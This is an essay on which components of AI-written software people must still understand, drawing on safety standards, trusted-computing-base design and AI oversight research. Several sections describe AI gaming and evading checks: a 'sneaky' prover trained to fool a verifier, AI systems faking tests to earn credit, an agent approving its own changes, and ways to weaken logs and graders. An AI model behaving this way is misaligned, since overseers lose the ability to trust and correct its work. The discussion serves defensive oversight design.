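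Higher levels require stricter testing. Suppose a steering program contains the line `if motor_hot and force_high: cut_power`. Level C of DO-178C requires tests that run every statement, and one test with both conditions true is enough. Level B also requires tests where each decision goes both ways, so developers add a case where the power stays on. At level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both true, only the motor hot, and only the force high. IEC 61508 highly recommends this last kind of testing at its level 4, and ISO 26262 does at its level D.

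The standards also promote legibility to some extent. At level C and above, DO-178C requires reviews of source code for accuracy and consistency. IEC 61508 calls for code that people can read and understand, and ISO 26262 lists comprehensibility and simplicity among the qualities of a good design. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, an article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes it as normal for a designer to be able to readily explain every aspect of a system.

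Even so, none of the three standards requires that, five years after a component is approved, someone can still predict what it will do. A signed review shows that a person looked at the code and raised no objection, which is weak evidence that they understood it. The standards come closest to requiring understandable code at certification, and after that they rely on records.

Safety engineers also accept some code that no person reads. Engineers often draw a control system as a diagram and have a program translate it into code. MISRA (2025), which publishes widely used coding rules for cars, compares such a program to a compiler. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* reports that the rules for machine-generated code "never read or modified by a human" have moved to a separate document. Leaving this code unread works because people understand the diagram and the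 translation follows fixed rules. An English prompt is far less precise than such a diagram, and a language model may turn the same prompt into different code each time. According to Parasoft, a testing-tool vendor, MISRA therefore holds code from language models to the same standards as human-written code.

### What regulators and standards bodies say about AI-written code

In 2025 and 2026, regulators published more about AI that runs inside an aircraft or car than about ordinary code written by AI. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) sets rules for the agency's own employees and contractors, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) is also internal. Neither relaxes the requirements for a manufacturer's AI-written code, which still has to meet the DO-178C objectives for its level.

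Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has been more specific about tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it proposed that an AI tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is fit to rely on, if people fully and independently verify its output (EASA, 2026). If they rely on the output without verifying it, they should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. DO-178C already treats conventional tools in roughly this way. EASA's broader guidance is still in draft. In June it released a new version of its AI concept paper, which it says extends to advanced automation where the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026).

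EASA's rule would let a manufacturer use an AI coding tool now, but the tool would save little work beyond writing the code, because somebody must still do all the verification. A second AI could review the code, but if nobody checked its findings, the manufacturer would be relying on that AI, which would presumably need qualification itself.

International standards bodies are still drafting standards on the use of AI in safety-related systems. ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report that covers using AI to develop safety functions. Its successor, TS 22440, will cover the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to BSI, the British standards body. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. ISO/IEC (2026) lists the third part, on examples,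 as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April. The ELISA slides also list a joint aviation standard, due at the end of 2026, from the engineering society SAE (as ARP6983) and its European counterpart EUROCAE (as ED-324). It grew out of work on AI in aeronautical systems.

Manufacturers already use AI in software work. In Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025), a software engineer describes working with the company's Code Assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications there. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026), a paper published by SAE, also describes language models that draft requirements for aircraft software. If one model drafts the requirements and another writes code to match, every trace between the two may be in order even though neither the requirements nor the code addresses a particular hazard. The traces are therefore of little use unless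 a person understands the requirements.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) that accepting AI code with minimal review offers "no path to certification" under any of the three standards, and they propose formal verification to supply the missing evidence. Their claim about certification seems right for the higher levels, but it is too sweeping for level E or QM, where the standards leave developers largely free.

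A trial at the car-parts maker AUMOVIO took a more careful approach. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, built an assistant that writes, edits and checks automotive code. They let developers run the check on any code, because the model that wrote the code is poorly suited to judging whether it needs scrutiny. Nine developers used the assistant on live projects for two weeks and reported using the check more than the other tools, including on code they had written themselves. But the check only matches patterns in the text and cannot follow data through a program. When the researchers ran it on 574 C functions, they found that the AI's versions broke fewer rules than the engineers' shipped code, but they attributed this to what the check rewards and did not conclude that the AI's code was better.

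## Choosing by what must be trusted, as security engineers do

Safety engineers mostly plan for accidents, such as a broken sensor or a slow reaction. Security engineers also plan for attackers, who look for weak components to exploit, however minor their jobs. So for each rule a system must uphold, such as "only the owner can read these files", security engineers work out the trusted computing base, the set of components that could break that rule.

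### What belongs in the base

Unmitigated Risk's essay *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* traces the principles behind the idea to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. It credits the formal version to the Orange Book, a US Defense Department standard from the 1980s for grading the security of computer systems. In the Orange Book, the base includes hardware as well as software. Designers had to keep the base as simple as its job allowed and make sure that nothing outside it could break the rule. For the stricter grades, they also had to move code that played no part in protection out of the base. If developers had added security to an existing system, the base usually included most of that system. Evaluators could test such a system but not analyse it thoroughly, so it could earn only a lower grade.

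A component belongs to the base because of what it could do, even if its work is trivial. Suppose an online backup service has a small program that makes thumbnails of customers' photos. If the program can open every customer's files and send data over the internet, a fault could expose all those files, so the program is in the base for the rule about reading. The billing system matters far more to the company, but it is outside the base if it cannot reach the files or the keys that protect them. If an AI wrote the billing system, nobody would have to read the code for this rule, though the company might have other reasons to do so.

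One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, "economy of mechanism", is especially useful for keeping the base small and readable. It means keeping protective code simple and short. Normal use doesn't reveal mistakes in this code, because most users never try to open other people's files. Someone therefore has to inspect it line by line, which is practical only if the code is short.

"Least privilege" means giving each program only the access it needs to do its job. The backup service could start a fresh copy of the thumbnail program for each photo, give it only that photo and block its access to the network. This would replace the thumbnail program in the base with the much more general code that enforces these limits.

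### Finding the members

Lie (2005), in *Minimizing the TCB*, proposes starting from the operation that matters for security and identifying all the code and data it needs. As a procedure, this has four steps:

1. State one rule, precisely enough that people could agree whether something had broken it.
2. Mark every component that enforces the rule, and every component that handles the protected material in a usable form.
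3. For each marked component, mark whatever could make it fail. This includes the libraries inside it, the operating system beneath it, and anything that can change its code, settings or keys.
4. Repeat step 3 for the newly marked components until nothing more is added.

In the first version of the backup service, an app on the owner's laptop sends files over an encrypted connection, and the company's servers encrypt them for storage with keys the company holds. The rule is that only the owner can read the files. Step 2 marks the app, the storage servers, the login system, the permission check, the thumbnail program and the tool staff use to look into customers' accounts. The next round adds the operating systems of the laptop and the servers, the encryption library, the store of keys and the system that installs updates. Another round adds the tools used to build all this software.

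In the second version, the app encrypts each file on the laptop with a key that only the owner holds, and the owner keeps a copy of the key on paper. The storage servers receive only encrypted data, so someone who controlled all of them still couldn't read a file. This removes the servers, the login system, the permission check and the staff tool from the trusted base. The update system stays in it, because one malicious update could make the app send the owner's key to anyone.

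With this change, the company can no longer make thumbnails, search the files or help an owner who has lost every copy of the key. The change is also easy to undo by accident. If the company lets owners view their files in a web browser, its web servers become part of the base, because they send the decryption code again at each visit and could send a version that copies the key.

Encryption doesn't help with the rule that no file may be lost, because a server can delete data it can't read. The next table compares the two rules.

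| Component | Only the owner can read the files (servers encrypt) | Only the owner can read the files (laptop encrypts) | No file may be lost (laptop encrypts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, encryption code and laptop's operating system | In | In | In |
| System that updates the app | In | In | In |
| Storage servers | In | Out | In |
| Login system and permission check | In | Out | In, because an impostor could delete files |
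| Billing system | Out | Out | In, if it deletes the files of customers who don't pay |

A team therefore needs a separate base for each rule. If it listed only the base for the rule about reading, it might leave the billing system to an AI and then discover that a billing error had deleted a customer's files.

Even the second version's base is far too large to read, because it contains the laptop's whole operating system. The developers have to rely on the maker of that system, or find a way to remove it from the base. They can still commit to understanding the parts they control, such as the encryption code and the update system.

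### Making the base smaller

Developers can separate the code that needs dangerous powers from the rest. Most of the backup app, including its windows, schedules and error messages, doesn't need the key. A small separate program could read the files, encrypt them and pass the encrypted data to the rest of the app. Apple's laptops allow a similar split in hardware. According to Unmitigated Risk, the programs Paprika and Secretive keep login keys in a separate processor, so even someone with full control of the main system cannot copy them. That person may still be able to get the processor to use a key, and so gain access to whatever it unlocks.

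Engineers can also move work outside the trust boundary. Once the laptop has encrypted a file, untrusted components can store it, copy it between cities and retry failed uploads.

Sometimes people can check a result instead of trusting whatever produced it. The app can keep a short fingerprint of each file, calculated so that making a different file with the same fingerprint is impractical. When the owner restores a file, the app recalculates the fingerprint and rejects the file if it doesn't match the saved one. The owner then doesn't have to trust the servers to return the right contents, but still has to trust them to return something. Proof checkers use the same approach for mathematics and code.

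Lie suggested running the security-critical part of an application in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that other programs cannot reach into. In slides for a 2005 talk, *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base*, he estimated how much this would reduce the code that must be trusted. An ordinary application depends on millions of lines of operating system code and is exposed to millions more in other applications. Moving the whole application into a virtual machine removes the exposure to other applications but still leaves an operating system of millions of lines. If only the critical part moves, it can run on a minimal operating system of about 10,000 lines, above a program of tens of thousands of lines that runs the virtual machines. This cuts the total about a hundredfold, from millions of lines to tens of thousands.

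Lie's figures are round-number estimates, but a reduction of that size would save readers a lot of time. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 25,000 hours to read 5 million lines, but only 250 hours, or about six weeks of work, to read 50,000.

### The tools that build the software

A compiler can change what a program does without leaving any sign in the program's source code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how to hide such a change even from someone who also reads the compiler's source.

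The trick works because developers often write a compiler in its own language and use the existing version to build the next one. Thompson began with a harmless example. To make a C compiler translate `\v` into a control character, a programmer writes the character's code, 11, into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the new compiler translates `\v` correctly. From then on, each compiled version passes the number 11 to the next, though it appears nowhere in the source.

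Thompson used the same method to hide an attack. He first changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program accepted a secret password as well as the real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After building this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source would use the corrupted compiler to do it, and would get another corrupted one.

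According to David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson successfully tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs, and nobody detected it. Thompson also corrupted the tool that could have displayed the compiled code. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that the same attack would work through other tools that handle programs, and even through the instructions built into a processor.

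Wheeler's reply was to use a second compiler as a check. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the second compiler T, and write c(s, X) for the program that compiler X produces from s. The test has two stages:

stage 1 = c(s, T)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

The program from stage 1 usually differs from A, because T translates source into different machine instructions. But if T translates correctly, the program behaves as the source specifies. In stage 2, this program compiles the same source again. If A has not been tampered with, it also behaves as the source specifies, so the output of stage 2 should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, the output of stage 2 lacks the attack and differs from A.

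T can be slow, or even contain malicious code, as long as it doesn't corrupt this particular result. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and every run of the test, including runs by strangers with other compilers. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

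A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source. If the source contains an attack, the compiler still passes the test, so somebody has to read the source. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a compiler's output may include the date or vary in other ways.

The update system can also deliver something different from what people reviewed. One remedy is a public log that lets people add entries but not quietly alter them. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes the software of its Private Cloud Compute servers in such a log, and its devices send data only to servers whose software matches an entry. If the backup app accepted only logged updates, the company could not send one customer a different version without leaving public evidence.

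### Whether AI makes each trusted line more expensive

Unmitigated Risk quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws, unnecessary exposed code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. He concludes that defenders should prioritize reducing exposed code and trusted computing bases. The essay adds that companies used to put off this work because attackers were unlikely to find any particular flaw soon. Its author builds and promotes products based on small trusted components, but AI developers have published evidence of their own.

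In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The search that uncovered it cost about $20,000, according to VentureBeat.

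OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a larger search of the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The kernel is the central part of the operating system on Android phones and most cloud servers. According to Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, AI agents first picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user could reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines. In the next 12 hours, other agents listed 2,308 possible bugs. Further agents reproduced 1,724 of these, built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, and wrote a patch for each flaw. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

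The agents examined about 2.8 million lines, 7 per cent of the 40 million, and found roughly one exploitable flaw for every 3,000 lines, at a cost of around 43 cents a line. These flaws matter to the backup service if the owner's laptop runs Linux, because a program that took full control of the laptop could read the files before the app encrypted them. Just reading those 2.8 million lines, at 200 lines an hour, would take one person seven working years.

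Reports of flaws have risen across the industry. Monthly disclosures grew from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. By 13 November the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double the figure for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Known attacks have grown more slowly. Greig reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total, which is a serious increase but far less than a tenfold one.

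Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. A large trusted base might therefore become safer over time, especially if its code rarely changes. But fixing flaws still takes people. OpenAI's security researchers review every exploit and patch from its pipeline, and in an early run they found that 20 of 200 claimed successes had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They also cite outages at several large organisations as a sign that rushed patches are breaking things. Greig reports that attackers are also getting better at using AI to study patches, so organisations have less time to install them.

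Dai Zovi's advice is therefore sounder than his multiplier. Each line in the base is now more likely to produce a flaw that someone has to understand and patch quickly, and a smaller base means less of that work.

### When smaller is not safer

A small program can still be dangerous if other components can use it to do too much. Suppose the backup app's separate encryption program accepts requests to return the unencrypted contents of any file. It might be only a hundred lines long and contain no mistakes, but the rest of the app could use it to read every file, so the whole app would be back in the base. A longer program that only returns encrypted data would be safer.

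In *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, Ghosn and Kogias make a broader case against counting lines of code. They study trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep a program's data away from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Attacks on these areas come through their interfaces, where protected code interacts with outside code. The Ahoi attacks, for example, sent malicious notifications, such as the interrupts that tell a program to stop and handle an event. They worked both against protected areas containing a full operating system and against systems designed to have very little trusted code. Developers of the small systems had written simplified code to handle notifications, without always considering how an attacker might use it.

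Ghosn and Kogias conclude that the size of code doesn't matter if it cannot use an interface that would leak or corrupt data. They would divide the protected software into modules and let only trusted ones access the network or storage. A large mathematical library that cannot send anything out would then pose no security risk.

The paper's proposal departs less from the Orange Book than its title suggests. If the library cannot send data out, it cannot break a rule about secrecy, so it was never in the trusted computing base for that rule. The proposal makes the base smaller, and one of the paper's two designs depends on "a single small privileged piece of code" to control all communication. The paper mainly objects to counting everything inside the protected area as trusted. It goes too far in calling the library harmless, because the library could still return wrong answers. If the rule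 is that results must be correct, the library is in the base.

Line counts can also mislead because developers can shorten code without making it easier to understand. Squeezing several conditions into one line leaves a reader with just as many cases to think through. Developers might also replace 2,000 lines of permission checks with a 300-line program that reads the permissions from a settings file, but then a wrong entry in the file could let a stranger read someone's data. The settings file is therefore part of the trusted base, and so is any AI agent that can edit it without approval.

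## Choosing by what people must be able to judge, as oversight research suggests

Safety and security engineers choose components by the damage they could do. Research on overseeing AI suggests also choosing the parts people need to understand in order to judge the rest. The field's central problem, called scalable oversight, is how to supervise AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. In software, the supervisor might be a manager who has to accept or reject a program she could not have written. She may still be able to judge the program if that is easier than writing it, or if other AI systems help her. She would then not have to understand every component, but she would have to understand whatever she uses to judge the others, such as the tests.

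*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) lists several approaches to oversight. In critique, one AI looks for faults in another's work. Amplification splits a hard task into simpler parts. In debate, AIs argue for competing answers and a person decides between them. In an early experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer timed questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They warned participants that the assistant often shaped later answers to fit an earlier mistake, so restarting the conversation could help. People and the assistant did better together than either did alone, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that other researchers have found the benefit of such teams depends heavily on the task.

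In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. But plain AI code review, a simple form of critique, is already routine.

### When judging is easier than producing

Suppose a shop chain wants a delivery route under 100 kilometres that visits fifty shops. Finding one may take a lot of computing, but anyone can check a proposed route by ticking off the shops and adding up the distances. If the program reports that no such route exists, people have no route to check. Work is much easier to judge when it comes with something that settles the question than when the judge has to rule out every alternative.

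Computer scientists study this situation as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In a good proof system, an honest prover can get true claims accepted (completeness), and no prover can get a false claim accepted, except perhaps by rare luck (soundness). The theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, but human reviewers skip checks and misread results.

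Code review is often hard because the worst mistakes can be things the author left out. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by the model GPT-5.4 to resolve reported issues in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, 76 of them because something was missing. One task was to make Django, a toolkit for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search. The AI added a check for values `not in (True, False)`, along with a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so Django still accepted 1. The code was relevant and looked right, and a reviewer could catch the mistake only by thinking of a case it didn't mention. A small AI reviewer that saw only the changed lines accepted all nine omissions in one sample.

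A reviewer also has to know what the code is for. A practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complains that with AI-generated code "you're reconstructing intent". A written specification makes the code easier to judge because the reviewer can compare the two.

### Training models to write checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to give answers that people could check more easily. They first trained a model on school maths problems purely to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI.

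The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover played one of two roles, chosen at random. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned them for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

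The next verifier trained on the latest sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively.

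The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. The method needs known answers to calculate rewards, so it doesn't directly help with work whose correctness nobody can establish. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model to make solutions readable, and Kim and Lee tried it. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. On school maths, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A model trained with a version of the original game got only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its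 score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Translating software would be harder than translating maths, where the translation only has to reach the same answer. If people read a clear translation of a program while the computer runs the original, somebody has to establish that the two behave alike on every input. It would be safer to run the clear version and accept any loss of speed.

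Stricter rules about how code is written may be an easier way to make it checkable. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, planted 11 backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) in a Python program and had a small AI model look for them. The model found 6 in ordinary code and 10 when tools enforced strict coding conventions and it could look things up with a 200-line documentation program. The conventions and the documentation program each helped. Such conventions are easy to adopt because engineering managers have long used them with human programmers. However, the sample was tiny and the reviewer was not a person.

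An AI reviewer is an imperfect substitute for a human one. When Rong and colleagues told models to answer as readers with a particular level of experience, the models' results did not reliably move closer to those readers' results. A team that wants legible code should therefore test it on the people who will read it.

### AI critics that help people find bugs

OpenAI also trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To know what the mistakes were, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated AI-written critiques of the code, partly on whether the critiques mentioned the planted bug or reported bugs that weren't there. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT. In one example, a program was supposed to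 open files only in the folder `/safedir`, and it checked that the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir-old`, would also pass.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and its longer critiques tended to contain more real problems and more false ones. People who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and they reported fewer invented ones only because they knew enough to reject a false report.

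False alarms are still a problem in more recent work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models flag correct code as faulty, and that asking them to explain their decisions and propose fixes can make this worse. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that in reviews with several rounds, a model may keep reporting a bug that is already fixed. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised summary of each change, with unchecked notes on what might be missing. Across 32 changes, it caught 91% of the bad ones but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

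### Whether AI reviewers can read what people do not

If AI critics can find more bugs than people, perhaps people should leave most code review to them, as *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus argues that when AI writes the code, they approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval gives no real assurance. An AI reviewer can examine every change together with the full files, the tests and the history. Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

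Monperrus concedes that an AI author and an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots, and suggests using several different models to guard against missed defects. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same faults:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 14% do when the second reviewer misses 70% of the faults the first missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models are especially likely to miss the same faults when both come from the same family and the reviewer has no specification, because the reviewer can only check the code against the code itself.

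The broadest evidence of shared errors comes from multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, weaker models got credit for wrong answers that the marking model had also chosen. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

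These studies give good reason to doubt that models from two companies are independent reviewers. But the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second reviewer will miss a bug. Experiments on code review have measured the effect of a second model more directly.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite the code but couldn't run it. The table shows how many final programs passed the hidden tests.

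| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review greatly improved GPT-5.5's code, even when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work. But when it reviewed code by Claude, the stronger writer, it broke 13 working programs and fixed only 3. Even with the best review, GPT-5.5's code did slightly worse than Claude's unreviewed code, so a team with access to both models would have done at least as well by having Claude write the code.

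Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-generated code and text. Two separate reviews by the model that had apparently written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, still missing more than two in five. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not verify some records of the same-model reviews.

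AI review has also proved useful in everyday work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimated that this reviewer could have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. Those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement, but the rest would still have reached users.

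An AI reviewer's findings are most convincing when people can test them. A working attack, like those OpenAI's agents built against Linux, proves that a flaw exists. If an AI reviewer finds nothing, the code may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed something.

Tests can help to settle which it is, but only if they are good. Guo and colleagues gave six AI reviewers the results of each project's official tests. The researchers had used the same tests to decide which changes were correct, so the reviewers in effect had the answers. Two of the six judged all 122 remaining changes correctly, but another still rejected 47% of the correct changes.

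The researchers also built a system that worked without the official tests. It combined automatic code checks, AI-written tests and an AI reviewer, and it caught 76% of bad changes but rejected 66% of good ones. Changes that failed one of the AI-written tests were faulty 82% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 30% of the time, hardly better than the 26% rate for all changes. The reviewer was a small, older model. Current ones would probably do better, but they would still need a reliable standard to compare the code with.

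AI review is therefore well worth having for code that nobody would otherwise read, but it is a poor replacement for people in deciding what the code should do. If AI writes the code, the tests and the review, all three can contain the same misunderstanding of what a customer wanted.

### The components that let people correct the rest

To supervise code they haven't read, people need a standard to judge it by, a reliable record of what it did, and the power to stop or change it. If they use AI to help, they also need an AI that earlier mistakes haven't corrupted. A component that provides any of these belongs in the core, even if its failure would do no immediate harm. A team can find these components by checking whether people would still notice and be able to fix the problem if a given component were wrong.

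A bug that shows customers the wrong delivery date does harm at once, but customers complain and someone fixes it. Suppose the program that runs the tests starts counting a crashed test as a pass. Customers notice nothing at first, because the product hasn't changed, but any later fault that makes a test crash can reach them while the team sees only passes. Faulty specifications and graders, which are programs that score an AI's work, can hide problems in the same way. Bodkin and colleagues list unfinished programs and faked tests among the ways AI systems have earned credit for work they haven't done. Before running the official tests, Guo and colleagues removed any tests the AI had added, to guard against interference.

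People can concentrate on the program that runs the tests, the rule for what counts as a pass, the expected results in the most important cases, and any change that removes or weakens a test. They don't have to read every test, which would be impractical for a suite like Bun's, with over a million checks.

A faulty log, or record of a system's actions, can also go unnoticed. If the logging component drops entries whenever the disk is busy, the service still works, but after a break-in, investigators can't tell whose files the intruder opened or which change let the intruder in. An AI's own account of its work is not enough. When Guo and colleagues planted 24 omissions, the agents' reports revealed only 19.

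More structured records are easier to navigate, but they can be wrong too. *AuditCoder* (2026) describes a system that links each part of a plan to its code, checks and repairs. In an automated audit of 200 tasks, an average of 97.25% of the final entries had all their main fields filled in, but that kind of audit can't establish whether the entries are true. People therefore need to understand the component that writes the log, and the AI whose actions it records should not be able to alter it.

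Permission checks often belong to the trusted computing base already. Oversight is another reason to understand them, because they determine who can change the system later. Suppose a mistaken setting lets an AI agent approve its own changes. If the next hundred changes are harmless, nobody will have a reason to look at the setting, and people will have no chance to refuse a later change that weakens a test or switches off a log.

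Code that trains or evaluates AI can pass its flaws on to later systems, much as Thompson's corrupted compiler passed on its attack. If an evaluation program accidentally includes the answers with the questions, the model's inflated score harms no customer, but the company may then trust the model to write and review more of its code, including the next evaluation. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws which get into a trained model may be impossible to detect and are expensive to remove, because the company has to retrain the model.

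AI already does much of this work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the result. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People who read a model's training code could learn what data the model learned from, what earned it rewards and how the company tested it. They would still not know everything about the model, because nobody can yet fully explain such models.

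Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding with something like an oral exam. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research or development, and those responsible would have to explain its design, behaviour and history without AI analysing the work or answering for them. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a fraction f of all such work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

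1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if a twentieth would. Random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single neglected grader or permission check. A team that has listed the components it relies on to judge the rest can examine the people responsible for each one.

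## Sorting one system by all three sets of rules

The rules based on harm, trust and oversight can sort the same component differently. In an invented example, a dispenser stores medicines on a hospital ward and releases them to nurses. AI wrote its 300,000 lines of code and maintains them. A pharmacist approves each order on a computer elsewhere in the hospital, which sends the order to the dispenser over the network. A nurse signs in with a badge, confirms the order on a screen and takes the medicine from a drawer that a motor opens.

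Real hospital systems can be this large. *A Lightweight Code Analysis and its Role in Evaluation* (Near, Milicevic and colleagues, 2011) describes software of about 250,000 lines that controlled proton-beam cancer treatment at Massachusetts General Hospital.

### Grading the components

The table gives the worst harm a fault in each component could plausibly do. For the trusted computing base, the chosen rule is that nobody can see a patient's record without permission. The last column, on oversight, shows whether people rely on the component to judge or correct the others.

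An operating system from another supplier keeps the components apart, so each can reach only what the developers have connected it to. The developers have given most components access to the full patient records, but the screen receives only the records that the signed-in nurse may see. It cannot send them elsewhere, and it restarts with an empty memory at each sign-out.

| Component | Lines | Worst plausible harm | In the trusted base for the privacy rule? | Needed for oversight? |
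|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-limit check | 500 | Severe: allows an overdose | No | No |
| Motor control | 12,000 | Severe: releases the wrong medicine | No | No |
| Clinician's screen | 40,000 | Severe: shows the wrong dose | No | Yes: nurses confirm orders on it |
| Sign-in and permissions | 5,000 | Severe: lets an impostor take drugs | Yes | Yes: controls who can approve changes |
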